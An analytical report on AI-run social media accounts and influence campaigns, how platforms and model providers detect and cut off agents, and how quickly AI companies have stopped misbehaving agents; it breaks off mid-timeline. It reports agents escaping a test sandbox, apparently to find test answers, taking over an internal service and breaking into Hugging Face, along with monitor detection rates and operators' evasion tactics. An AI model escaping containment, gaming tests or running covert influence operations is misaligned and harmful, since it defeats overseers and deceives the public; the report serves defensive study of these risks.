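Nobody has yet followed a large set of AI-run accounts from creation to removal. The evidence comes from a few cases in which a language model wrote an account's posts, and sometimes chose its actions, while the platform enforced its rules as usual. Some of these accounts stayed up for months. For most of them, only rough limits on how long they were online are known.

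### Bots that posted their own error messages

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found the first large case because its operator had carelessly left ChatGPT's refusals in the accounts' tweets. They searched Twitter for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. The search led them to 1,140 accounts that promoted cryptocurrency websites. They named the network *fox8* after one of the sites.

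The bots had posted 1,205 tweets that revealed they were bots. About 81% were refusals to write something hateful or otherwise harmful. Another 12% came from requests the model couldn't carry out, such as browsing Twitter or playing a game. Because harmful requests are the most likely to trigger a refusal, the 81% figure doesn't show what share of all the network's tweets were meant to be hateful. The operator could have hidden most of these messages by filtering out a single phrase, and the search would have missed a network whose operator did so.

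The program apparently posted whatever the model returned, without anyone reading it first. The bots used the model largely to reply to people and sometimes chatted with one another. There is no sign that the model planned the campaign or decided which accounts to open, so fox8 was closer to scripted bots with better text than to AI agents.

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and the paper was published in July 2023, so the bots had used ChatGPT for at most about eight months when the researchers exposed them. The accounts themselves may have been older.

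### Comments that people checked first

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a more careful operation on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where people post opinions for others to argue against. They used one model to guess a poster's age, gender and politics from earlier posts, and another to write a tailored reply. A researcher read each reply before it went up. Over about four months from November 2024, their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the voice of a rape survivor or of a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

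The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them in March 2025. In late April, the moderators made it public. They listed 13 accounts that were still active and said that Reddit had already removed others. Reddit then banned the rest.

An account present from the start would have lasted about five months. The 13 surviving accounts can't be used to calculate a survival rate, because the list leaves out the accounts that Reddit caught earlier. The experiment is also weak evidence about unsupervised agents, since a human reader would have stopped the kind of message that exposed fox8.

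### Automated posting on seven platforms

In their 2025 experiment, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran one of their invented personas without a human reviewing its posts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a post from each prompt in a spreadsheet. An image service drew the same fictional person every time, and other AI tools could turn the picture into a short video. A commercial scheduling service then published the post and recorded the result in the spreadsheet. This worked on all seven platforms without anyone intervening, and €10 paid for hundreds of videos or thousands of images.

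The model chose the words and the workflow fixed everything else. By the definitions used here, this is still a scripted bot.

The researchers had opened four accounts on each platform. Two months after the experiment began, Bluesky removed all four and X removed two, both citing inauthentic behaviour. If no other accounts were lost, 22 of the 28 were still online. But the researchers had also bought fake engagement for the posts and followers for the X accounts, so the two platforms may have reacted to the purchases and not to the AI-written posts. To separate these effects, the researchers would need to buy the same engagement for accounts with hand-written posts and accounts with AI-written posts, then compare them.

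### The agent-run campaigns of 2026

On 18 September 2026, the New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel were using AI for much more of the work in their influence campaigns. According to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), the groups built hundreds of agents from freely available Chinese models. The agents set up fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with political posts and coordinated their messages. US officials and researchers described the campaigns as relatively crude, but among the first in which agents running on Chinese models did nearly all the work.

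The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and were active during the first half of 2026. They had nearly 80,000 followers, about as many as the network of 35 Iranian accounts in Meta's August report. Both sets posted memes, criticised Republicans, and tagged journalists and politicians, so they are probably the same accounts. If so, some may have lasted about six months, though neither description gives a creation or removal date.

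The two descriptions differ on how much the AI did. Meta wrote that AI had generated "some" of the network's content and otherwise referred to human operators. This may be because Meta saw less of the operation. A platform can see logins and posts, but it can't directly see whether a person or a model chose them. US intelligence agencies also investigated the campaigns and may have had evidence from outside the platforms.

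One of the Israeli campaigns involved IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), co-founder Maor Sellek said that the company bought 10,000 accounts and gave agents control of them, but that only about 1,000 were operational. The agents ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. Sellek said the agents were not very successful at increasing engagement, and called the project defensive research into how people might misuse such models.

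Some of IntelEye's 9,000 missing accounts may have been blocked before an agent ever used them, and others may never have worked, so platforms did not necessarily stop 90% of the accounts. Sellek also had an interest in making the project sound small.

Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to an Israeli operation, apparently run for several paying clients. The operators had connected their software to an AI service that wrote comments to suit each post. Clusters of automated accounts used those comments to make the network's main accounts look popular, which the operators called "Mother-Child". Israel is not among the countries Meta lists as targets of the operation, so this was probably not IntelEye's network.

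This network probably survived for at least two months. Some of its bots took part in New York's mayoral campaign, which ended in early November 2025, and Meta took most of the actions in its report during the first half of 2026. Individual accounts may have lasted for less time than the network.

Some networks are only suspected of being run by AI. Ettinger (2026) reports in *Ben-Gvir's secret online army?* that FakeReporter, an Israeli watchdog, identified more than 100 fake accounts promoting the far-right party Otzma Yehudit and linked them to the office of the party's campaign manager. The accounts had AI-generated profile pictures, and FakeReporter suspected that AI also ran them because their comments were so uniform, but people working from a shared script can produce equally uniform comments.

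| Case | Accounts | What the AI did | Time online | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox8 | 1,140 | Wrote tweets and replies | At most about 8 months on ChatGPT before exposure | Researchers searched for refusal messages |
| Zurich experiment | 13 survivors | Profiled users and wrote comments that people checked | Up to about 5 months | The researchers told the moderators |
| NATO centre's test | 28, with one persona automated | Wrote and illustrated posts | 6 removed after two months | The researchers published their results |
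| Iranian network | Probably 35 | Reportedly almost everything | Possibly about 6 months | Meta's internal investigation |
| IntelEye | About 1,000 working, of 10,000 bought | Reportedly ran the accounts | Unknown | New York Times investigation |
| Israeli operation for hire | 1,259 | Wrote comments automatically | Probably at least 2 months (operation) | Meta's investigation |
| Pro-Otzma Yehudit network | More than 100 | Made profile pictures, perhaps more | Unknown | FakeReporter's investigation |

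These survival times are not unusual for fake accounts. On Facebook, half of the ordinary accounts in the 2025 purchase experiment would have lasted about seven weeks, and some bots from earlier rounds were still active after almost two years. An AI-run account may last six months because of its language model, or because its platform removes fake accounts slowly.

### Whether behaviour still gives them away

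All the covert networks in Meta's August report used generative AI, some only for profile pictures. Meta says it found them through their behaviour, their technical traces and the links between accounts, and that detection based on behaviour still works however convincing the text or pictures are.

For example, one network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write unique articles for its news sites, but one cluster of its accounts posted identical messages in quick succession. Similarly, the accounts in FakeReporter's case varied their wording, but they repeated one or two arguments under each post and all connected to a few real accounts belonging to the party's campaign.

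Yang and Menczer had found the same thing in the fox8 network. Software designed to recognise AI-written text couldn't reliably tell the bots from human users, but the accounts' interactions with one another revealed the network.

A simple calculation shows why better writing doesn't remove this evidence. Suppose there are 10,000 political posts in a month, and two unrelated users each comment on 60 of them at random. The number of posts on which both would comment is, on average:

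60 × 60 / 10,000 = 0.36

Two accounts that an operator uses to support each other might both comment on the same 30 posts. Rewriting the comments would not change that number. The operator could have the accounts comment on different posts, but then readers would no longer see what looks like several people agreeing.

Real users don't choose posts at random. Two genuine supporters of the same politician may comment on dozens of the same posts, so a platform needs more evidence than that before it suspends them. An operator who wants to persuade people one at a time doesn't need the accounts to comment on the same posts at all. Behavioural detection should therefore work better against fake accounts that comment together than against a single account that works slowly on its own.

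Cyabra, which sells fake-account detection, thinks operators are moving in that second direction. Its analysis for Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues compared bots from 2018–2023 with bots from 2024 and 2025 on X, Facebook, TikTok and VKontakte. The older bots mostly boosted one another. The newer ones posted less, used fewer hashtags and wrote relevant comments under posts by journalists, influencers and other people who already had an audience. Their network of contacts included many real users.

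Cyabra's main example is the discussion after Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025. It judged about 800 of 3,622 profiles (22%) to be inauthentic. Many used AI-generated images and plausible local names, and they tried to shift blame away from Russia.

The comparison is useful evidence of a change in tactics, but it has two weaknesses. The older group included accounts from commercial sellers, held in the NATO centre's own archive, so part of the difference may come from comparing hired spam bots with political campaigns. Cyabra also gives no removal dates. It says it could recognise the new accounts, partly from their coordinated timing. If anything, this suggests that platforms could recognise them too, and it doesn't show that they failed to.

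In *Beyond Spam Bots*, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) argue that a system of several agents can invent varied personalities, imitate human behaviour and change tactics faster than moderators can respond. In one test, they tried to get eight language models to produce misinformation. Claude 4 Sonnet did so for 5.75% of the prompts, DeepSeek-R1 for 74.25% and a model with its safety training deliberately removed for 80%. An operator can therefore easily find a model that will write misinformation. But the test did not involve a social platform, so it can't show whether anyone would detect accounts run by these models.

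As their second piece of evidence, they describe a seven-day campaign against heart medication. Five invented people, among them a doctor and an anxious patient, discussed the drugs in a Reddit forum for people with health anxiety. The system then spread the story to X, Instagram and Facebook. By the end, the campaign had supposedly reached more than 85,000 people, and 347 real users had repeated its claims. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia conclude that the platforms' detection failed.

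It is unclear whether this campaign reached real people or took place in a simulation. If it was a simulation, no platform had a chance to detect it. If it was real, a week is too short to show that the agents were unusually hard to catch, since half of the cheap bots on X last about two weeks. The personas also joined the same Reddit discussion within 45 minutes, which is the kind of coordination that behavioural detection is designed to catch, though five accounts might be too few for Reddit to notice.

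Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* tracked Russian and Chinese influence accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. The accounts halved the number of posts they published, which fits the argument that operators now prefer quieter accounts. But the number of active accounts did not rise much, staying between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and operators reused old accounts for new campaigns. Two Six Technologies infers that few operators use agents to open accounts, either because they lack the skills or because X's defences are good enough to stop them.

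These figures include only accounts the company recognised. The bot farm X announced in August 2026 had about 200,000 accounts, so the company's count may cover only a small part of the total, or the two companies may be counting different things. Agents good enough to pass as ordinary users would be missing from both counts.

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia disagree with Meta less in practice than it sounds. Like Meta, they want platforms to look for coordination and patterns of behaviour instead of judging individual posts. Meta says it has not yet seen criminals and influence operators use agents extensively at scale, and it expects that defenders' advantage will probably not last forever. The available evidence supports Meta's view that behavioural detection still catches AI-run networks, but does not show what share of them it catches.

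### The accounts nobody has found

Suppose 20 covert networks are using AI on a platform, and its investigators find 12 of them from their behaviour. The platform can truthfully report that all 12 used AI and that it found them all from their behaviour. If there were 200 networks and it found the same 12, its report would be identical, even though it would have caught 6% of the networks instead of 60%.

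Even Meta's list includes one network, the fake Burke Institute, that it found only through a tip from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 34 of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere, and their dates ran from September 2025 to May 2026. The site may therefore have been in use for eight months or more. This doesn't show how long the network's social media accounts lasted, but it suggests that the operation had plenty of time to attract attention before the two companies acted. OpenAI could see part of the operation because the operators used its models, but it could not have seen agents running on a downloaded copy of DeepSeek in the same way.

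Meta estimates that fake accounts make up 4% to 5% of Facebook's daily users, but the estimate doesn't separate AI-run accounts from the rest. Even a careful reviewer may struggle to tell from an account's posts whether an AI runs it, as moderators on Reddit discovered.

The lifespan of AI-run accounts is easier to measure when the operator has a complete list of them. The Zurich researchers and the NATO centre both had one, but the centre automated only one persona, and people checked every comment in the Zurich experiment. IntelEye's project was far larger and gave the agents more freedom. The company's records could show how many of the 10,000 accounts worked when it bought them, when each one stopped working and whether a platform had suspended it. If the company's purpose was to improve detection, publishing those dates would help.

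## Where an AI agent can be cut off, and what platform terms allow

Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to "find us customers" on social media. The agent needs an account to post from, a login, a program that carries out the model's decisions, access to a model, a computer to run on and somebody to pay for it all. Each of these is a *control point*, meaning that whoever provides it can cut the agent off. The platform provides only the account, so another company may be able to stop the agent even if the platform never notices it.

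### The seven control points

| Control point | Who can act | What they can see | What a cut stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account on the platform | The platform | Posts, logins, device details | Everything the agent does through that account | The agent and its other accounts |
| Credentials the user lent | The user or the platform | Which app holds a token, but little if the agent has the password | The agent's use of that account | The account itself, and the agent elsewhere |
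| Agent software | Its developer, or whoever runs it | The task and each action, if the software reports back | Every agent that needs the developer's servers | Copies that run without those servers |
| Model access key | The model provider | Prompts, answers and the customer's billing details | Every agent that uses the key | The accounts, and the same software on another model |
| Hosting | The hosting company | The customer and the traffic, but usually not the content | Everything on the rented machines | Copies on another host |
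| Payments | A bank, card issuer or payment processor | Who paid whom, and how much | Renewals and new purchases | Anything already paid for |
| The model's files | Whoever holds a copy | Nothing, unless they also run the model | That copy | Every other copy |

An agent usually needs an account, a login, software, a model and a computer all at once, so losing any of them stops it, at least for a while. Suppose Facebook acting alone would remove half of a set of agent-run accounts in 49 days, its half-life for bought accounts in 2025, and the model provider acting alone would cut off half in 7 days. If both act at a constant rate and independently of each other, their rates add up:

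1 / combined half-life = 1/49 + 1/7 = 8/49

The combined half-life is about 6 days, so the faster company accounts for nearly all of the effect. A second company adds much less if both wait for the same newspaper article before acting. If the operator can switch to another model within an hour, being cut off by the provider only interrupts the agent.

How easily an agent can be cut off without logging the user out depends on the credential it uses. An app that a user authorises on X receives a token, a string of characters that lets it act without the password. The user can revoke the token and stay logged in. But an agent that works inside the user's own browser uses the user's logged-in session, so the platform can't easily cut off the agent without logging the user out too.

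X's newest bot accounts are very easy to cut off. *X launches API for business chatbot accounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the example of a coffee bar whose bot takes orders by message. Nobody can log in to such an account, because it has no password. The bot acts only through a secret token, which its owner can replace or revoke, according to X's *Manage bot accounts with the Chat API*. Its profile also names the X account that owns it.

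Agent software is a strong control point when it can't work without its developer. The shopping assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and waits for instructions, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Perplexity could stop every copy by no longer sending instructions.

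Companies that run their own agents can also buy a kill switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt one request, one agent or a company's entire account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the block works even if the agent tries to evade it. But the product can block only the credentials it controls, so an agent with a password saved elsewhere might keep working.

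A hosting company often deals with the operator only through another company. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, forbids customers from selling or transferring their access keys. It holds customers responsible for the people who use their services and requires them to suspend anyone they know is breaking the terms. If an agent runs on a small company's service that itself runs on AWS, a complaint may have to go through both companies before it reaches someone who knows the operator.

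Cutting off payments usually works slowly, because the operator may have paid for a server or model credit in advance. Blocking one card may not prevent the next purchase. For example, Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) allow Amazon to charge any other valid payment method on the account if the chosen one fails.

The model's files are the last control point, but they offer little control over open-weight models. A developer can stop offering the download, but existing copies will keep running. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. According to Axios, the center believes that existing versions of the technology need hardening against tampering and that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate. Chips already in use would presumably be unaffected.

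### Four kinds of agent

Case (a) is an agent on a company-run model with a known customer, such as the shop owner. If it starts sending unwanted messages to hundreds of people, the owner has good reason to switch it off, since X's *Automation rules* (2026) make users responsible for what apps do with their accounts. If the owner doesn't notice, the platform can suspend the account or the provider can disable the key.

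The provider may also be able to see the instructions, which show whether the owner told the agent to spam or only to find customers. The provider can't do this for businesses whose contracts forbid it to store their prompts. Since so many agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, the three companies that run these models could stop most commercial agents. A scripted bot has no model provider, so the platform has to infer the operator's purpose from the posts.

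In case (b), the agent uses stolen or resold access to the same kind of model. The provider can still see the prompts, but the account is in the name of a victim or a reseller. Disabling a stolen key stops both the agent and the victim's own software, and the operator can switch to another stolen key. A reseller's key may carry requests from thousands of customers. The provider must then ask the reseller which customer is responsible, or cut them all off.

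Platforms face much the same problem with hijacked accounts. But unlike a scripted bot's operator, an AI agent's operator has to keep replacing model access as well as accounts.

Case (c) is a hostile operator who runs an open-weight model. The Iranian and Israeli campaigns of 2026 reportedly used Chinese models of this kind. If the operator runs the model on their own machines, no provider can see the prompts or disable an API key, and no hosting company can switch off the computer. The platform then faces much the same problem as with a scripted bot, except that the agent writes better and can change its approach when something fails.

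An operator who uses an open-weight model may still depend on a provider. The largest models need expensive chips, and many companies rent out access to models that anyone could download. An operator who rents access falls under case (a) or (b).

In case (d), no operator is in control. The shop may have gone bankrupt and left the agent running on a rented server, or an agent may have escaped the limits its developers set. Warning, suing or arresting the operator would not help. An abandoned scripted bot repeats its instructions until its login expires or the server bill goes unpaid. An agent might stop for the same reasons, but one with money and the right tools might instead open a new account after losing its old one.

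When the escaped agent belongs to an AI company, that company is usually the operator, the software developer and the model provider. OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can tell within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios. Staff who are unsure must therefore pause the agent, whereas social platforms usually leave an account online when they are unsure about it.

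The procedure works only if the monitor raises the alarm. Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time and 20 never. It must have caught the other 12 between one and nine times each, so its overall detection rate was between 23% and 47%. Ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to spot, but an agent running on copied open-weight files may have no monitor.

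### What the rules allow

X permits a good deal of automation, including automatic posts of news, weather data or sports results. It bans automatic likes, duplicate accounts, and automatic replies triggered by a certain word in a stranger's post. The shop's agent would break this last rule if it searched for a hashtag and replied to everyone who used it, and so would a scripted bot. An AI system that writes replies also needs X's written approval in advance. X requires automated accounts to carry a label, name their operator in their bio, and link to an account that a person manages.

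Bots must also use X's official *API*, which lets programs send requests to X directly. An agent that clicks through the X website in a browser, as a person would, breaks the rules even if everything it posts is honest and labelled.

This rule is practical because X can see which app sent each API request and refuse any it does not want. In February 2026, X began to refuse automated replies unless the author of the original post had mentioned or quoted the bot, according to PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026). X can enforce this without detecting bots. But the restriction applies only to the API, so a spammer can have an agent type replies into the website instead, where X must first work out that no person is typing.

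Since 31 March 2026, Reddit has shown labels on the profiles of automated accounts it permits, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. One label is for apps built on Reddit's developer platform, and another is for other automated accounts that Reddit has identified or that their developers have registered. Social Media Today reports that Reddit restricts bots it detects without a label and may ban them.

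Reddit may also ask the operator of a suspicious account to confirm that a person is behind it. Posting too quickly can trigger the check, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. The University of Zurich researchers could probably have passed, since people were behind their accounts. The check can stop an operator who has thousands of accounts and few people to confirm them, but it does not reveal who or what wrote a particular comment.

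LinkedIn has long banned bots that send messages or comment without its authorisation. Meta has long required permission for automated data collection, and its ban on inauthentic behaviour applies to agents too.

Model providers' rules mainly cover what customers use the model for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid fraud and covert influence campaigns, regardless of the software used to post the text. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) also require individual users of the chatbot Grok to follow an acceptable use policy, while developers and businesses have separate terms. Grok and X belong to the same corporate group, so if somebody used Grok to run an agent on X, that group could cut off both the agent's account and its access to the model.

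Amazon requires every request from an agent to contain the word "Agent" and the agent's name. The agent must not imitate human typing or solve CAPTCHAs, must answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer, and must stay away if Amazon tells it to. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements* lists the clause as unique among the 352 platforms ConductAtlas tracks, and as still in force on 11 August 2026.

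The rules cover any software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for somebody, so many scripted bots count as agents too. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* introduced similar requirements for its sellers. In reply, one seller asked about ordinary software that fetches orders and sends back tracking numbers, and another asked whether a reimbursement service counted as an agent.

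### Amazon and the shopping agents

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity has tested whether a website can use the law to keep out an AI agent that a customer has chosen to use there. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not be authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to add an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

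In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that it entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out that order. The anti-hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. They relied on the fact that only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots on that computer and sends them to Perplexity, which returns instructions. In an earlier case that Facebook brought against Power Ventures,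 by contrast, Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, thinks the appeals court was right because users operate the tool. Kieran McCarthy, a legal commentator, had called the first decision "a shockingly poor effort". In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), he writes that the appeals court appears to have agreed.

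Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect, because a delivery app's customers order through the app, while Comet's users shop through their own Amazon accounts. But Amazon does pay for the servers that handle the traffic. It also has commercial reasons to object, since it says it has to filter out AI-generated traffic before it charges advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, and agents skip the personalised suggestions on its pages.

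The ruling covers only Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far, and leaves open claims under other laws, such as breach of contract. Cooley points out that a company might still be liable if its agent had more autonomy or if the company's servers communicated directly with the website. The court stressed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). If nobody were directing the agent, as in case (d), the court would have no obvious user to identify as the one who accessed the website.

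On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the court misunderstood how the assistant communicates, its conclusion about who accessed Amazon might not hold.

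Meanwhile, Amazon blocked another agent without a court's help. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an AI assistant that can shop for its users, and declined Amazon's request to remove Amazon from it. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began telling Muse's users, in a popup on its site, that an unauthorised agent had violated the conditions of use. Muse kept running everywhere except on Amazon.

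Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, but evidently found a way to recognise it. A product with many users probably leaves a recognisable pattern in its traffic. A hostile operator who builds an agent for private use gives Amazon far fewer examples to learn from.

Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Both statements may be true, since Meta would still be storing the password even if Muse never saw it. If Amazon suspects misuse, changing the password would shut out Muse but also force the customer to log in again on every device.

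In the popup, Amazon reminds customers that they have agreed to its conditions, which make them responsible for everything that happens under their account. This makes contract law awkward for Amazon to use, because the people it can most easily punish for an agent's behaviour are its own paying customers.

### When automation is allowed

An agent that acts through a real customer's account has most of the marks of a genuine user: a real name, an ordinary history and a working card. If it runs on the customer's computer, the device and internet address are also the usual ones. The technical signs that help expose fake networks therefore make the agent look like an honest person. Suspending the account would also punish the customer, whose only mistake may have been to trust an unreliable program.

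Allowing AI agents makes it harder for a platform to remove hostile ones, even when it can tell that software controls an account. Suppose hostile operators run 100 automated accounts on a platform that detects automation perfectly. If the platform bans all automation and everyone else complies, the detector flags only those 100 accounts. If the platform allows agents and 1,900 honest users adopt them, the detector flags 2,000 accounts, of which 5% are hostile. The platform then has to judge what each account is doing before suspending it.

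This judgement can be difficult. Two honest shops may use the same agent software and model to reply to the same popular post, and their replies could look more alike than those of a hostile network whose operator gave each account a different personality.

### Identifiers and signatures

If honest agents identified themselves, platforms could rule most of them out when looking for hostile ones. Amazon requires agents to include an identifying line of text in each request, but any program can copy that line, so a hostile agent could call itself Muse. It could also leave the line out.

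A digital signature is much harder to fake. The agent's developer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The software signs each request with the secret key, and the website uses the public key to check that the request came from that developer and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, works like this.

Signed requests would save time mainly after somebody notices a problem. The platform would know at once which company to contact, and could send it the signed requests as evidence. It could block the agent without locking out the customer. Platforms could share information about the same agent, which they can't easily do with fake accounts that use different names on each site. If the signature also identified the individual customer, the developer could stop one agent and leave the others running, but every website could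 then track that customer.

Signatures would help most in case (a), because the company behind the signature knows its customer. They would also help in case (d), since the developer may be able to stop the agent after its owner disappears. In case (b), the signature may lead to the victim whose access the operator stole.

Agent identification can make hostile agents easier to find, because it shrinks the group the platform has to search, but it can't show whether an agent is honest. A signature only shows where a request came from. A hostile operator with an open-weight model has no reason to sign its requests, and if it does sign them, it can use a key registered to a shell company. The table continues the example of 1,900 honest agents and 100 hostile ones, and assumes that no hostile agent identifies itself.

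| Honest agents that identify themselves | Unidentified automated accounts | Share that are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 5% |
| 90% | 290 | 34% |
| 99% | 119 | 84% |

At 90%, most of the unidentified accounts would still be honest, so the platform would do better to send warnings than to suspend them all. At 99%, it could reasonably restrict the remaining accounts first and let their owners appeal. The table also assumes the platform can detect automation perfectly, but an agent that imitates a person well enough would never appear among the 119.

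Getting to 99% may be difficult, because even honest developers can have good reasons not to identify their agents. Perplexity knew that Amazon wanted to block its assistant, and an identifier would have made that easy. X and Reddit offer automated accounts that identify themselves benefits such as permission to use the API or to post without the threat of a ban. But Amazon's conditions let it block any agent at its sole discretion, even one that has followed every rule, so a developer who expects to be blocked gains little by complying.

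## How quickly AI companies have stopped abusive customers and their own agents

The provider of a control point can cut an agent off, but must first notice that something is wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute have published at least some dates for ten cases since September 2025. In three of them, a model provider banned customers, and in the other seven, agents went beyond their instructions during training or testing.

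In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date, usually the day of an announcement. Dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

| Case | Began | Detected | Stopped | Those affected told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage group using Claude | Unknown | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days | Within about ten days |
| Russian and Iranian influence operations using ChatGPT | Unknown | By 8 October | By 8 October | By 8 October, in a public report |
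| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Ended unnoticed | By September |
| Three other Claude incidents | April (the earliest) | 24 July | Ended unnoticed | From 27 July |
| OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Ended unnoticed | 10 September |
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | 19 July | 19–20 July | 20 July |
| UK AI Security Institute test | 25 July | By 4 August | 28 July | By 4 August, in a public report |

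In five of the seven agent incidents, nobody seems to have stopped the agent. It had finished its run weeks or months before anyone noticed what it had done.

### Customers the companies banned

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. The group succeeded in a few cases, and Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an investigation that took about ten days, during which the company banned accounts as it found them and warned affected organisations.

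Facebook's policy in 2018 was to watch a sophisticated network until the company had little left to learn from it. Anthropic's approach gave the group earlier warning that it had been detected, but waiting could have allowed more break-ins. The ten days cover the whole investigation, so Anthropic probably removed the first accounts sooner. It is unknown how long the group had been using Claude before Anthropic noticed.

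OpenAI announced on 8 October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, that it had banned the Russian and Iranian customers. The Russian operators ran a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets.

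An earlier OpenAI ban gives a rough estimate of how long an operation can run before OpenAI stops it. Paganini (2026) reported in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* that in August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted a fake index of national "sovereignty". The index probably belonged to the fake Burke Institute, whose articles carried dates going back to September 2025. If those dates are genuine and the operators used ChatGPT from the start, they had access to it for most of a year. But they could have backdated the articles, and OpenAI may have closed the accounts well before it announced the bans.

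### What a ban leaves running

A ban disrupts an operation more when the model was doing more of the work. In the espionage campaign, Claude carried out most of the hacking, so the group would have had to find another capable model or do far more by hand. Anthropic's bans probably interrupted the campaign but didn't prevent the group from starting again elsewhere.

The Russian centre depended on ChatGPT much less. Its operators mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also used it to forge leaked documents. But much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Losing ChatGPT would not have stopped their research, and another model could write the reports.

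OpenAI's public report may have hurt the operators more than its ban did. An employee who learns who is really paying for the research may resign, and an editor who has published articles by an invented journalist may delete them. Neither would happen if OpenAI closed the accounts quietly. The report may also have helped platforms and newspapers recognise the operators' other work.

The operators' reports to their superiors gave OpenAI an unusual view of activity outside its own service. The operators claimed that news outlets had picked up their stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one. They had a reason to exaggerate to their bosses, so OpenAI checked the claims. It found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. Banning the operators' ChatGPT accounts can't remove those stories.

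This evidence doesn't show how often banned customers return. A provider could recognise some of them by their payment details or similar prompts, but it could not track anyone who moved to a downloaded model. For a fair test, researchers could follow a set of banned operations for six months and record how many continued with another model, but they would need data from more than one company.

### The Hugging Face break-in

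The break-in at Hugging Face has the most detailed timeline of these cases. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, apparently to look for the answers to their test questions. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

- **Late May:** an internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
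- **27 June:** a security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test, and the on-call responders advise that they don't need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** responders find that agents have taken over an internal service. They take it offline and rebuild it.
- **7 July:** the hacking tests resume.
- **11–13 July:** agents break into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses an intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
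- **19 July:** another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests.
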